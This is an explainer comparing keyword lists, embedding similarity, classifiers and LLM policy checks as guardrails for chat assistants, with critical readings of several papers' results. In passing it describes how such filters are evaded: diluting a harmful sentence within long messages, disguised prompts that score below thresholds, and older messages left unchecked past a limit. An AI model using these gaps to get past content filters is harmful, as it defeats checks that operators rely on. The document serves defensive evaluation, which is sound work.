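Suppose the company that wants to keep quiet about its job cuts stores the example "When will the company announce the layoffs?" An employee then asks, "Will everyone on my team still be working here in March?" No word in this question belongs on a blocklist, so expanding "layoff" would not catch it. The question may still be close enough to the example to match, because both are about people losing their jobs.

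### One search per keyword or one per message

Expansion runs one search per keyword before any messages arrive, so a person can approve or delete the terms it returns. With whole-message matching, every message needs its own search, and nobody sees the result before it takes effect.

| | Expanded keyword list | Whole-message matching |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings to compute | One per keyword, in advance | At least one per message |
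| What a person can review | Every term | The examples, but not the messages they will match |
| Correcting a wrongful block | Delete or restrict one term | Change an example or the threshold, which affects other messages |
| Words with several senses | Need a context marker | The rest of the message shows the sense |
| A harmful phrase in a long message | As easy to find as in a short one | Other text can dilute it |

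Embedding a message adds little delay. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports an embedding time of about 35 milliseconds per prompt on a Tesla T4, a common graphics processor. At that speed, embedding an assistant's 10,000 daily messages takes about six minutes, compared with just under two hours for ARBITER, the guard model that writes out its reasoning. A keyword filter is faster still, and it keeps working if the embedding model goes offline. By default, API7's AISIX gateway blocks any request it cannot embed.

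Reviewing 50 example messages is easier than reviewing 1,000 expansion terms, but it reveals less about what the guardrail will block. A reviewer who sees "redundancy" in a list of terms can predict that it will block a question about backup servers. With example messages, the reviewer has to test whether "When will the company announce the layoffs?" will also block "When will the company announce the bonuses?"

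Whole-message matching handles the question about backup servers better, because the word "server" shows which sense of "redundancy" the employee means. It is less good at recognising what the person wants. In API7's own test, harmless questions on a forbidden topic often scored as high as attacks.

### Long messages

Many sentence encoders compute an embedding by averaging over all the words in a text. Harmless sentences can therefore dilute a harmful one. In a simple model, the harmful sentence has the embedding (1,0), each harmless sentence has (0,1), and the message's embedding is the average of its sentences. With *n* harmless sentences, the message's similarity to a stored example at (1,0) is

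1 / √(1 + n²)

The similarity is 1 for the harmful sentence alone, 0.71 with one harmless sentence, 0.32 with three and 0.11 with nine. The real decline is slower, because the embeddings of unrelated sentences are seldom at right angles and the encoder processes the sentences together. Still, a ten-sentence e-mail with one question about layoffs could easily fall below a threshold that catches the question alone, while a keyword filter would find "layoffs" in both.

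One remedy is to compare each sentence separately, but each comparison adds another chance of a false match, just as each extra term on a keyword list does. Splitting the message also removes context. In "It's happening on Tuesday. Forty people in sales. Don't tell anyone yet", no single sentence is clearly about job cuts.

AISIX splits conversations into messages because a short attack inside a long conversation would otherwise score like noise. It doesn't split messages into sentences. By default, it checks up to eight user messages per request, starting with the newest. It would normally have checked older messages when they were new, but if someone submits an existing conversation with 20 user messages, it leaves the oldest 12 unchecked unless the administrator raises the limit.

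AISIX always compares the agent's reply as a single text, so a long reply that mentions the job cuts in one sentence also has the dilution problem. AISIX also holds back the whole reply until the check finishes. Users of a chat assistant that normally shows its answer word by word would notice this wait much more than the 35 milliseconds for an embedding.

### Matching the nearest example

The simplest version is a list of forbidden examples:

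1. An administrator writes the examples and sets a similarity threshold.
2. The software embeds the examples once and stores the results.
3. When a message arrives, the software embeds it and calculates its cosine similarity to every example.
4. The guardrail blocks the message if the highest similarity reaches the threshold.

If a message scores 0.31, 0.58 and 0.44 against three examples and the threshold is 0.55, the software blocks the message because it matches the second example. A new example takes effect as soon as the software has embedded it, with no training. A few dozen examples also don't require a vector database or approximate search.

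AISIX can also use examples of permitted messages and refuse everything that resembles none of them. This suits an assistant with a narrow task, but people don't stay on topic in every message. "OK, thanks" resembles no example question about refunds, and AISIX refuses the whole request if any message in it scores below the threshold. API7 therefore recommends setting the threshold below the score of the lowest-scoring message that should pass, which also lets more unrelated messages through.

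Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* describes a similar guardrail that runs a small embedding model locally. By default, a message must resemble every phrase on the list to pass. An administrator who enters forbidden phrases and forgets to change this setting would block nearly all ordinary messages. Cloud APIM gives two example messages but no error rates.

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes NVIDIA's open-source toolkit of the same name, which gives the nearest examples to a language model instead of classifying a message by similarity alone. A developer writes sample messages, gives each a short label such as "ask about layoffs", and specifies what the assistant should do for each label. When a message arrives, the software puts the five most similar samples and their labels into a prompt, and the language model writes a label for the new message. If the developer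 has defined a response for that label, such as politely declining, the assistant follows it. Otherwise, the language model chooses the next step. The model then writes the reply in a final call.

A poor match does less damage in this design because the language model can ignore a sample that doesn't fit. But the model has to be called three times in a row, which made a reply about three times as slow and expensive as usual.

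Rebedea and colleagues tested how often the model chose the right label, using 231 banking questions with 77 possible labels and 226 small-talk messages with 76. The results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, were:

| Samples stored per label | Banking | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 82% |
| All available | 77% | 89% |

Current models would probably do better with few samples. Checking a message against a guardrail's two or three rules is also easier than choosing among 77 labels. But if an administrator writes one example per rule, the guardrail will probably miss many ways of asking the same thing.

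Another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, gave the exact banking label only 38% of the time because it often used its own wording. When the software also accepted labels with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a defined one, the figure rose to 73%. Exact label matching, like a keyword list, misses different wordings of the same idea, and embeddings helped match them.

NeMo can also skip the labelling call and choose a label from embeddings alone, according to NVIDIA's developer documentation page *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config*. The developer can set a minimum similarity and have the language model label any message that falls below it. This saves time on messages that closely match a sample, but a harmless message can closely match one too. According to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*, the search currently defaults to an exact comparison with every stored sample and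 no similarity threshold.

### Distance to an average

A guardrail can also combine all its examples into one average embedding, or centroid. For examples e₁ to eₙ, this is

c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Averaging the examples' embeddings means each message needs only one comparison. This works if the examples form a single cluster, but it can fail badly if they don't. Suppose a company forbids questions about job cuts, embedded at (1,0), and about executive pay, embedded at (0,1). The average is (0.5,0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each example and 1.0 to an unrelated message at (0.7,0.7). With a threshold of 0.8, the guardrail would let exact copies of both examples through and block the unrelated message. Comparing each message with its nearest example would classify all three correctly.

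In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation in Export Control Dialog*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi compared a centroid with a trained classifier for a Japanese assistant that covers export-control rules. They wanted to refuse unrelated questions before those reached an expensive language model. For the centroid, they averaged the embeddings of 86 questions about export control and refused any message too far from that average. The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. They trained it on the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones.

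They then disguised 336 unrelated questions to look relevant, at five levels of disguise. The table shows how many the guardrails correctly refused at the lowest and highest levels:

| Embedding model | Centroid, lowest | Centroid, highest | Classifier, lowest | Classifier, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
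| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the centroid is considerably more robust holds only for bge-multilingual-gemma2, the largest model, which is about ten times slower than the sentence-bert model. With the other four models, the classifier did better at every level of disguise on these questions.

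Even the 100% is hard to interpret, because a guardrail that refused everything would have scored the same. All 86 questions about export control had gone into training, leaving none for the test, so the experiment could not measure how many legitimate questions the guardrail would refuse.

The same problem affects the English test. Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 unrelated questions and gave them to the guardrails trained on Japanese. The centroid refused between 27 and 34, depending on the embedding model, and the classifier refused 33 or 34. The embedding model trained only on Japanese refused all 34 with both methods, perhaps because any English text looks unlike a Japanese question about export control. Rzepka and colleagues nevertheless take the high scores as evidence that multilingual models carry the topic across languages. A useful test would also have counted how many relevant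 English questions passed.

### A classifier trained on embeddings

A trained classifier can separate messages that are very close together, if it has labelled examples of both kinds. The simplest common type, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a learned weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Suppose "How do I get away with money laundering?" has the embedding (0.8,0.6) and "How do I report money laundering?" has (0.6,0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so a threshold that catches paraphrases of one would probably block both. The classifier, with weights of (10,−10) and a constant of 0, gives the first a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12. It can separate them because training gives more weight to the differences that matter for the rule, whereas cosine similarity treats all differences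 alike.

When a guardrail compares whole messages, a person can no longer see what caused a block. A guardrail based on the nearest example can at least show that example, but a classifier's weights apply to hundreds of numbers that have no individual meaning.

Reflex-Guard puts seven kinds of classifier on top of the same embeddings, each with 384 numbers. One of the seven looks up the five nearest training prompts, so the experiment also compares nearest examples with trained classifiers directly. The collection has 30,568 prompts, about half of them harmful. These are the results for four of the seven at the default threshold of 0.25, with the average delay for the whole process:

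| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.2% | 95.9% | 70 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.1% | 95.8% | 55 ms |
| Logistic regression | 93.6% | 94.7% | 53 ms |
| Five nearest prompts | 96.3% | 86.0% | 89 ms |

The first two combine hundreds of small decision trees. They were only slightly better than logistic regression, which apparently could extract most of the useful information from the embeddings. Looking up the nearest prompts missed 14% of the harmful ones, about three times as many as the other methods, and was slower because it had to search the training data.

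The paper's summary gives a recall of 95.9% at 37.6 milliseconds, but no single classifier achieved both. HistGradientBoosting achieved the recall, and LightGBM achieved the delay, which excludes some of the overhead. The 99th-percentile delay was much longer, between 285 and 492 milliseconds for the four classifiers above. The claim that Reflex-Guard is faster than Llama Guard 2 is plausible but does not rest on a direct comparison, because the 255-millisecond figure for Llama Guard 2 comes from earlier work on other hardware.

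The accuracy results have a more serious problem. Ahmed and colleagues describe a test set in which 56% of the prompts are harmful, all from sources they had not used for training. But the accuracy, precision and recall they report for all seven classifiers are consistent with each other only if about 51% were harmful, as in the whole collection. They may have tested on a random part of the collection instead, which would be a much easier test because most of the harmful prompts would come from the source they trained on.

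It is also unclear how many harmless prompts Reflex-Guard blocks. The precision and recall of HistGradientBoosting imply that it blocked 5% or 6% of them. Elsewhere, the paper reports that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.25 would block none of them.

Ahmed and colleagues tested three kinds of disguised harmful prompts. At a threshold of 0.25, the guardrail caught all 160 prompts of two kinds and none of the 60 of the third. At 0.03, it reportedly caught all 220 without blocking anything harmless. But the paper also reports that most prompts of the third kind scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. The complete failure on the third kind at 0.25 is more believable because it fits all the reported scores. A disguised prompt can evidently get past a guardrail that checks the whole message, even one that does very well on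 ordinary harmful prompts.

Reflex-Guard leaves the embedding model unchanged. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) also trained the embedding model, to move safe and unsafe prompts further apart. This addresses a weakness of off-the-shelf embeddings, which contain no information about the rule. They trained on 8,637 labelled prompts from AEGIS, the earlier version of AEGIS2.0, and tested on another 1,037. The best version had an F1 score of 0.89, the same as two guard models at least a hundred times larger.

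However, Zheng and colleagues copied the larger models' scores from other work and removed ambiguous prompts from their own test set. The larger models had to classify those prompts, so their task was probably harder. The comparison of delays is even less reliable. It gives 0.05 seconds for the small model and more than 140 seconds for a version of Llama Guard. The second figure is hundreds of times the delay given in the Reflex-Guard paper for a model of similar size. The small model also reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, so it would miss a harmful sentence near the end of a longer message rather than dilute it.

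### Guardrails that read a written policy

Stored examples can define what a guardrail blocks, but they can't spell out exceptions. The company might want to forbid questions about its own job cuts but allow questions about layoffs at competitors or about employees' legal rights. It can write this rule in two sentences and have a language model check each message against them.

In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such instructions. They gave the system 100 conversations that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote a first set of instructions and applied them to simulated versions of the conversations. It broadened instructions that missed harmful conversations, narrowed those that caused false alarms, and merged similar ones. It kept a change only if the F1 score did not fall. The process reduced 23 instructions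 to six, took 46 minutes and cost about $20. One of the six is to ignore playful conversations as long as everyone is comfortable with them, a condition that would be difficult to express as a similarity score.

They compared the result with three other guardrails on the same 652 conversations, half of them harmful. The last two columns are a projection for an assistant that receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, assuming that the error rates stay the same:

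| Guardrail | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful caught, out of 100 | Harmless blocked, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 95% | 32% | 48% | 32 | about 170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 50% | 66% | 50 | about 100 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 93% | 87% | 93 | about 2,000 |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 91% | 93 | about 1,000 |

Lattice has the best F1 score, but in the projection it blocks about 1,000 harmless messages a day. The F1 score doesn't reflect this because half of the test conversations are harmful, so even a high rate of false alarms hardly lowers precision. The projection probably overestimates the number, since the harmless conversations in a collection about safety are likely to be more sensitive than ordinary office questions. But a company that chose a guardrail by its F1 score could still wrongly block far more messages than it expected.

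Lattice also had an advantage over the others because it learned from 100 conversations labelled by the same standard as the test. Llama Guard applied its own definition of harm, which may explain part of its low recall. Broadhurst and colleagues adapted Lattice to 100 conversations about ethics without using the labels, and its F1 score rose from 86% to 93%. They appear to have measured the gain on the same conversations, so it may be smaller on new ones.

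The running cost is another open question. Broadhurst and colleagues divide the $20 by 36.5 million conversations a year and get almost nothing per conversation. This leaves out the cost of running the language model that has to read every conversation. If the software checks the six instructions separately, it makes six calls per conversation, while an embedding classifier needs one pass through a much smaller model.

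### Comparing an expanded list with message matching

None of these experiments compares an expanded keyword list with whole-message matching on the same data. Lattice comes closest, but its keyword list was not expanded and its version of NeMo relied on gpt-4o-mini, so the results don't show how well embedding matches would do. At 95% precision, the list's recall would have to rise from 32% to 80% to equal NeMo's F1 score. Expansion would have to add many terms without causing more wrongful blocks, and the experiments on drug slang and hate speech give little reason to expect that.

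A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting material, such as 20 keywords and 20 example messages from the same administrator. Researchers would expand the keywords, adjust both guardrails until each blocked 1% of a sample of harmless messages, and then count how many harmful messages from a later month each one caught. They would report results for long messages, paraphrases and code names separately, because the two methods should fail on different ones.

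A company can also run both. The list can catch a code name such as "Project Maple", and message matching may catch "Will everyone on my team still be working here in March?", which the list will always miss. If the list catches 60% of harmful messages, message matching catches 70%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 88%. But running both can also block more harmless messages, up to 5% if the list blocks 2% and message matching blocks 3%.
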